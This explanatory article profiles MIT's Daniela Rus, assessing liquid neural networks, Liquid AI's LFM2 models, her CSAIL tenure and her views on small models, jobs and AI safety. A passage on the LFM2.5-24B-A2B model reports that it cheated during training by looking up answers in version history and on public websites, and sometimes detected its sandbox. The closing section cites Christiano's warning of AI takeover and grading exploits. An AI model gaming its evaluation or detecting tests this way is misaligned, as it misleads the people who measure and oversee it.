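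In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared CfC with an LSTM on four tasks. CfC was slightly more accurate at recognizing digits recorded by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames (99.4 percent against 99.1). The LSTM was more accurate on hand-drawn sketches (97.0 percent against 95.8). It also misread fewer handwritten characters (10.9 percent against 12.4), though it was the larger network on that task. Thu and colleagues state at one point that CfC had the lower handwriting error, but their own figures show the opposite.

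They also tested both networks with part of the input missing. With 30 percent of the digit data missing, CfC still got 92 percent right and the LSTM 77 percent. But with 30 percent of the sketch data missing, the LSTM led by 74 percent to 69, and CfC overtook it only when half or more of the data was missing.

The fourth task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The larger CfC network raised two false alarms and the LSTM raised 151. Thu and colleagues see this as a clinical advantage, since staff stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. But the CfC network detected only 10 percent of the sepsis cases, against 22 percent for the LSTM, so neither would be much use on a ward. Every result comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences unreliable.

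These studies suggest that liquid networks have an advantage on at least some tasks when conditions change or data go missing, but give little reason to replace an LSTM that already works on clean, familiar data.

### Is a small network easier to inspect?

The founding group also claimed that people can understand small networks. In IST Austria's 2020 announcement, Hasani said that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this was impossible for larger models. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), for example, describes a neuron in a driving NCP that makes finer adjustments when the car is to the right of the lane's center.

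Farsang and Grosu tested the claim more broadly in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026). They trained nine types of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, to steer, and examined the neurons' activity during a simulated one-kilometer drive. In every type, including the LSTM, the activity of some neurons roughly followed the bends in the road. It did so more smoothly in the liquid networks, and newer variants with a second liquid mechanism did best overall. The original liquid network, however, steered less accurately on average than the LSTM, with a validation error of 0.181 against 0.145, although it did slightly better when sharp turns counted for more. Grosu co-invented liquid networks, so the test is not fully independent.

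When Farsang and Grosu gave the ordinary networks more neurons, to match the parameter count of the most complex liquid variant, those networks became harder to interpret. In a network with few neurons, each one has to represent something meaningful. Much of the interpretability therefore comes from the small size, whichever equation the neurons follow.

Even with only 19 neurons, the network can be only partly explained. Researchers can see that a neuron's activity follows the road on one drive, but they can't infer from this how it will respond on a new road. The convolutional network that feeds these neurons is also hard to interpret. Researchers can map the pixels that influence it most, which in the 2020 study lay along the curb and the horizon, but they can't tell from the map what the network does with those pixels.

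### From liquid networks to Liquid AI

Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023. Hasani became chief executive, Lechner chief technology officer and Amini chief scientific officer. Rus is not one of the company's executives and has continued to run CSAIL. TechCrunch reported in December 2023 that the company had raised $37.5 million at a valuation of $303 million. A year later the chipmaker AMD led a $250 million round, and Bloomberg reported that the round valued Liquid AI at more than $2 billion. That valuation predates all the models described below.

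The company's business is AI that runs on a customer's own device instead of in a data center. In *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context* (Anthony, 2026), chief operating officer Jeffrey Li stressed that a phone or a car has fixed computing power. The software must therefore fit the hardware. Liquid AI is working with Mercedes-Benz to put its models in cars.

In July 2025 Liquid AI began releasing LFM2, its second generation of "Liquid Foundation Models," with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. The language models have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, and there are also versions for images and speech. Despite the name, they do not use the liquid equation.

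Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains why. The engineers searched through many possible designs, training candidates and measuring their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip. They scored quality on more than 50 tests. The building blocks they considered included CfC and Liquid-S4, another descendant of the liquid equation. The designs that won used neither. They combined two components that are common in other language models:

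- **Gated short convolutions** mix each token (a word or piece of a word) with its immediate neighbors. The layer multiplies the signal by one set of numbers computed from the input, blends it across three adjacent tokens, then multiplies it by a second set.
- **Grouped-query attention** lets each token draw on any earlier part of the text. It is a version of the attention used in most large language models that needs less memory.

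In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, ten layers use the convolutions and six use attention. None has a time constant or a differential equation. The input does control the gates, much as it controls f in a liquid unit, and the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) calls LFM2 "liquid-inspired." But input-dependent gates are much older than liquid networks, and the LSTM has had them since 1997.

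The company had good reason to want this search to favor its founders' invention, so the result is good evidence that liquid units were not the best choice for language on small devices. The result also fits the founders' 2020 warning about long-term dependencies. It isn't evidence against liquid networks in drones, where the inputs and the task are different.

The new design is fast, but not the fastest on every measure. In Liquid AI's own tests on a Samsung Galaxy S25, the 1.2-billion-parameter model generated about 70 tokens per second after a short prompt, compared with 55 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 68 for Google's Gemma-3-1B. Gemma was faster than Liquid AI's model on the other three speed measures.

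The largest model so far is LFM2.5-24B-A2B, released on October 13, 2026. It has 24 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, which keeps it fast. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), the model keeps its predecessor's mix of short convolutions and attention, so it also lacks the liquid equation.

Liquid AI published scores comparing the model with three rivals on 16 benchmarks. The closest rival was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is about 50 percent larger. By the company's figures, each of these two models outscored the other on eight benchmarks. Liquid AI's model did better at following instructions and on most tests of using software tools, scoring 27.7 to Qwen's 8.7 on AutomationBench. Qwen did much better on science questions and at fixing real software bugs, where it scored 66 percent to the Liquid AI model's 51.

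The company also disclosed that the model had cheated during training by searching for answers to programming tasks in a project's version history and on public websites instead of solving them. At times it detected that it was running in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. Liquid AI tightened its sandboxes in response and says the published scores come from sealed ones. The model is also far too large for the neuron-by-neuron inspection that the founders had once offered as a main advantage of their approach.

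### Other companies and boards

Three more companies grew out of Rus's research. She co-founded Venti Technologies in 2018 with Heidi Wyle, Saman Amarasinghe and Xinxin Du. The company applies self-driving technology to vehicles that move cargo around ports and logistics yards, where speeds are low and routes are known, much as they were for Rus's golf carts in Singapore. The Routing Company, which she co-founded in 2019, makes software that assigns passengers to shared vehicles and plans the routes, mainly for public transit agencies.

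Rus founded Themis AI in 2021 with Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi. Its software estimates how uncertain an AI model is about each answer, so that users can tell which answers not to trust.

Rus also sits on the boards of two public companies, the research firm Gartner and Symbotic, whose business of building robotic systems for warehouses is close to her own field. As a co-founder of Liquid AI, she has a commercial interest in the small, efficient models she recommends in public.

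## What has she done as director of CSAIL, and what does she say about AI?

MIT formed CSAIL on July 1, 2003, by merging its Laboratory for Computer Science with its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both had grown out of Project MAC, which began in 1963 with a $2 million defense research grant and did early work on letting many people share one computer. CSAIL is now the largest laboratory on MIT's campus and part of the university's Schwarzman College of Computing. Its research includes robotics, machine learning, the theory of computation and computational biology.

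Professors and senior scientists run CSAIL's research groups with support from outside grants, so the director has limited direct control over them. In a podcast interview, Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), Rus said that a leader who tells researchers to work on a topic will fail unless it interests them, and that a topic they choose themselves will stall if nobody can find the resources. She sees her job as proposing problems too big for any one researcher's expertise, then matching researchers with funding.

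Rus began working on whales after hearing a lecture by Roger Payne at a gathering of MacArthur Fellows. Payne had spent about 40 years identifying whales from a clifftop with binoculars, paper and pencil. Rus offered to build him robots, and in 2009 her students' drones filmed whales off Argentina. After a later workshop at Harvard, Rus, Payne and others applied to the TED Audacious Project, which funds large charitable projects, and won money for Project CETI.

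### Running the laboratory

Rus became co-director of CSAIL's Center for Robotics in 2005 and was associate director of the whole laboratory from 2008 to 2011. Anant Agarwal became director in July 2011 but left within a year to run edX, MIT and Harvard's online learning venture. Rus succeeded him on May 23, 2012, MIT News reported. She is the first woman to lead CSAIL or either of the laboratories that merged to form it, according to CSAIL's Project MAC anniversary website.

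When Rus was appointed, MIT News reported that the laboratory had 900 members, more than 100 lead researchers and about 50 research groups. It had printed the same figures when announcing Agarwal's appointment the year before, so they were probably not a fresh count. IEEE Spectrum has since put the number of groups at 60, about a fifth more. But groups vary in size, and without a comparable recent headcount it is unclear how much the laboratory has grown.

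In 2012 CSAIL's sponsors included the US defense research agency DARPA, NASA and companies such as Boeing, Microsoft and Toyota. The 2015 Toyota center, which Rus directed, expanded Toyota's relationship with the lab. In 2019 the US Air Force and MIT set up an AI Accelerator, to which the Air Force planned to contribute about $15 million a year. Rus is its MIT director, according to Spain's BBVA Foundation, which awards science prizes. Companies can also pay to join CSAIL Alliances, which gives them access to students and to joint research on subjects such as financial technology.

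In 2018 CSAIL began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. In 2019 the US government sanctioned iFlytek over allegations that its technology had helped the authorities carry out surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. MIT reviewed the relationship, and the agreement was over by April 2020.

Rus also served as deputy dean of research at the Schwarzman College, according to the business school INSEAD.

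### Chairs, academies and prizes

After she became director, MIT appointed Rus the Andrew (1956) and Erna Viterbi Professor. The appointment probably dates from 2013, since MIT CSAIL's undated notice mentions a course she helped launch that spring. The Viterbis endowed the chair in 1999 to recognize work in communications and signal processing, and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest was its first holder. In the notice, CSAIL also praised Rus's teaching. Two classes in her advanced robotics course had published research with her, one on an automated greenhouse and one on robots that assemble Ikea furniture.

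She now holds the Panasonic chair instead of the Viterbi chair. The exact date of the change is unclear, but the BBVA Foundation's biography already gave the new title on March 27, 2026. MIT's Technology Licensing Office still used the Viterbi title in June 2026.

Rus joined the National Academy of Engineering in 2015, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2017 and the National Academy of Sciences in 2024. The American Academy shares the initials AAAS with a separate organization, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. INSEAD uses "AAAS" for the American Academy, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi lists Rus as a fellow of "AAAS" and, separately, as a member of the American Academy. She may belong to both organizations, or the university may have listed one honor twice.

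Her later prizes include the Engelberger Robotics Award in 2017 and a technical award from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2023. In 2025 she won the IEEE Edison Medal for "sustained leadership and pioneering contributions in modern robotics." She received the Bavarian prize in 2026 for particular lines of research, from robot collectives to brain-inspired AI, and accepted it in Munich on July 23. It carries the most money of any German prize for technology and engineering, according to Gordon and Shipps, who write for CSAIL.

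Rus has also advised the White House as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts, and the Pentagon as a member of the Defense Innovation Board, which focuses on technology. The Abu Dhabi university's biography describes both positions in the past tense.

### AI with a body

Rus published two books with the science writer Gregory Mone in 2024. *The Heart and the Chip*, about robots, came out in March, and *The Mind's Mirror*, about AI, came out in August. Discussing the first book on an MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, she predicted that robots, like smartphones, would go from being luxuries to everyday tools. She imagines a shop where a customer describes a job, such as playing with the cat, and collects a custom robot within 24 hours. She also imagines her father, who has trouble lifting and digging in his garden, wearing a powered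 suit that adds to his strength.

In April 2024 she gave a TED talk, *How AI will step off the screen and into the real world*, about what she then called physical intelligence and now usually calls physical AI. Her point was that AI could reason but mostly stayed inside computers, while robots could act but followed fixed programs. She wanted to combine the two. Rus described three parts of the work:

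- **Thinking:** the AI must be small enough to run on the robot's own computer.
- **Design:** a person types a request such as "Make me a robot that can walk forward." Software proposes a shape, materials, motors, sensors and a control program, then tests and revises the design in simulation.
- **Learning:** people wear sensors while they do kitchen tasks, and a robot learns from records of their muscle activity, posture and gaze.

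Rus thinks robots need more than video to learn many physical skills. In a 2026 interview, PBS's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, she gave the example of dragging a suitcase. Pulling it uphill takes more force than pulling it across a smooth floor, but a video doesn't record the force. Some researchers are betting that robots can learn enough from very large collections of video. Rus accepts that this will work for some tasks, but says nobody yet knows which ones.

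She also stresses the limits of current robots. At a demonstration, she asked a humanoid robot to water a plant, and it did so slowly but well. When she asked it to water her friend, it prepared to pour water on his shoes. At Davos in January 2026, she suggested that people try using a phone with only their fingernails, because robot hands are hard and lack skin's sense of touch. She added that a laboratory could build a robot to fold laundry and load a dishwasher, but it might cost half a million dollars (Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026)). On the same panel, she questioned Elon Musk's forecast of millions of humanoids in factories within the year, saying that she liked his vision but thought he "sometimes gets the timing wrong."

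### The case for small models

Rus argues that much of AI should run on phones, cars and robots instead of in data centers. She often points out that a car traveling at 60 miles per hour can't wait for a distant computer. If the reply took five seconds, the car would cover 440 feet (about 134 meters). Running AI on the device also keeps private data there and saves energy. She compares the change to the arrival of the personal computer, which gave ordinary people computing power once limited to organizations that could afford mainframes. She doesn't expect data centers to disappear, because some problems need very large models.

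These are good reasons to use small models, but they are not specific to liquid networks. Self-driving cars already run their driving software on board, and several of Liquid AI's competitors also make models for phones. Rus makes stronger claims about her own group's technology, and some of them go beyond the evidence.

Rus told PBS that liquid networks "continue to learn after training." But their parameters stay fixed once training ends. Only their internal state and response speed change, which does not give a network new skills.

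She also said that liquid networks use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than traditional models. A network of 19 neurons needs little energy, but so would any other network that small. She did not compare networks that do the same job equally well, which would be the fair comparison. In a talk on AI governance in July 2025, she warned that AI would use 12 percent of US power by 2030 (Digital Watch, *The State of the model*, 2025). Projections of about that size usually cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

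In the same talk she said that simply making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns, and she repeated the point to PBS in 2026. But large models have continued to improve quickly, and Rus told Automated in May 2026 that AI agents' ability to write code was "absolutely extraordinary." Large models may still have the ceiling she predicts, but their recent progress does not show where it is.

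All these arguments favor products that Liquid AI sells. She often mentions the company and calls it "our" startup, so audiences can usually see the connection. When the PBS host asked whether innovators should start building on liquid models, she answered "Absolutely" and said the company's models had about a million downloads a week. However, her TED talk promoted liquid networks without mentioning Liquid AI, which she had co-founded the year before. At Davos she called Venti, which automates port trucks, "our company," but she introduced Symbotic, a warehouse firm whose board she sits on, only as "the company Symbotic."

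She also said at Davos that Liquid AI's small models use liquid networks, but the company's published language models do not. Her statement could be true of private models made for particular customers, but it is misleading about the ones the company is best known for.

### Jobs

Rus said in July 2025 that "AI does not automate professions. AI automates tasks." She says most jobs mix routine work, such as handling data, with applying expertise, managing people and doing unpredictable physical work. She says AI will take over the routine part and leave people more time for the rest. She compares this to the creation of the nurse practitioner role in the United States, where nurse practitioners took on simple medical care when there were too few doctors.

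The comparison supports only half of her case. It shows that one profession can survive handing over some of its tasks. But those tasks went to people, who gained jobs, whereas here they would go to software.

Rus also argues that new technology creates jobs that nobody foresees. She points out that in 2000 nobody was predicting the work that would come from smartphones, cloud computing and social media. She adds that population growth is slowing, so "we will run out of workers before we run out of jobs." Venti's business fits this argument, since she says ports are short of drivers. But a shortage of drivers does not help an office worker whose tasks a program can do, and earlier technologies could not do as wide a range of mental work as AI can.

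In 2026 Rus told PBS that people were unlikely to lose their jobs to AI but might lose them to someone who used it to be more productive. She accepts that current workers will have to adapt very quickly, and recommends that everyone learn what AI can and can't do.

### Safety and regulation

Rus has worked on physical safety for years. Her group began its driving project in 2015 by inviting engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers to a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" She says, for example, that a hacker could swap a car's controls so that a driver who tries to brake turns right instead. Researchers have already demonstrated attacks of this kind.

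Her group's technical answer to unsafe decisions is BarrierNet, which she described in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*. It adds a final layer to an AI model that keeps the robot's actions within limits defined as safe. The underlying method, called a control barrier function, gets stricter as danger approaches. Suppose a robot must stay at least one meter from a wall, and its permitted approach speed each second is half the distance it has to spare:

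| Distance from wall | Distance to spare | Maximum approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 meters | 4 meters | 2 meters per second |
| 2 meters | 1 meter | 0.5 meters per second |
| 1 meter | 0 meters | 0 |

If the AI model outputs a higher speed, the layer substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule. BarrierNet also learns during training how strict the rule should be in each situation, so the robot is not more cautious than necessary. The guarantee depends on accurate data about where the wall is and an accurate model of how the robot moves, so the rule cannot protect a pedestrian the sensors miss.

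Such rules also do nothing about people who misuse AI, whom Rus calls "supervillains." Her examples include automated phishing messages and a fake video of a chief executive that persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars. In July 2025 she listed privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks as AI risks that are already here. She expects effects on jobs and the erosion of expertise next, followed by damage to the climate and the loss of human agency.

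Her general answer is "AI stewardship," which she said is "not about slowing innovation" but about "guiding it wisely." In her view, some problems have technical solutions, while others need new laws, social agreements and public education. She also said that AI is moving faster than governments can build effective rules for it. On security, an article of hers for the World Economic Forum similarly warns that people are giving machines more autonomy much faster than they are building the protections those machines need.

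Governments probably can't catch up with the technology unless they act much faster or slow it down. Rus rejects slowing it, and in these talks she does not say which laws she wants or who should enforce them. Her position is therefore compatible with almost any regulation short of a pause.

### Who stays in control?

Rus told PBS that robots and AI are tools, neither good nor bad in themselves: "They are what we choose to do with them." When she received the Bavarian prize, she said, "It's not a battle between humans and machines," and described the two as one system that can solve problems neither could solve alone. In her TED talk, she called for "human guiding hands over AI sooner rather than later."

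Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, sees a much greater danger. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," as Forbes Australia reported that month in *"Sock puppets"*. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

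The disagreement is about whether AI will reliably do what people choose. Unlike a hammer, a trained model might work toward a goal its owner did not pick, if its training rewarded something slightly different from what its makers wanted. Liquid AI's October 2026 model cheated during training, which was a mild case of this. The cheating was far from a takeover, but it shows that the problem Christiano describes can appear even in a model from Rus's own company, and that calling AI a tool does not settle who controls it.

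Rus has come closest to this subject by listing "loss of human agency" among the long-term risks. She did not explain in the talk whether she meant people relying too much on machines or machines escaping human control.

Other researchers have taken public positions through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." In October 2025 a third letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs...*). Five Nobel laureates signed that letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety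 Newsletter #65*.

Rus does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these letters or replied to Christiano. Her opposition to slowing innovation suggests she would reject a pause or a ban, but it does not show how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is.
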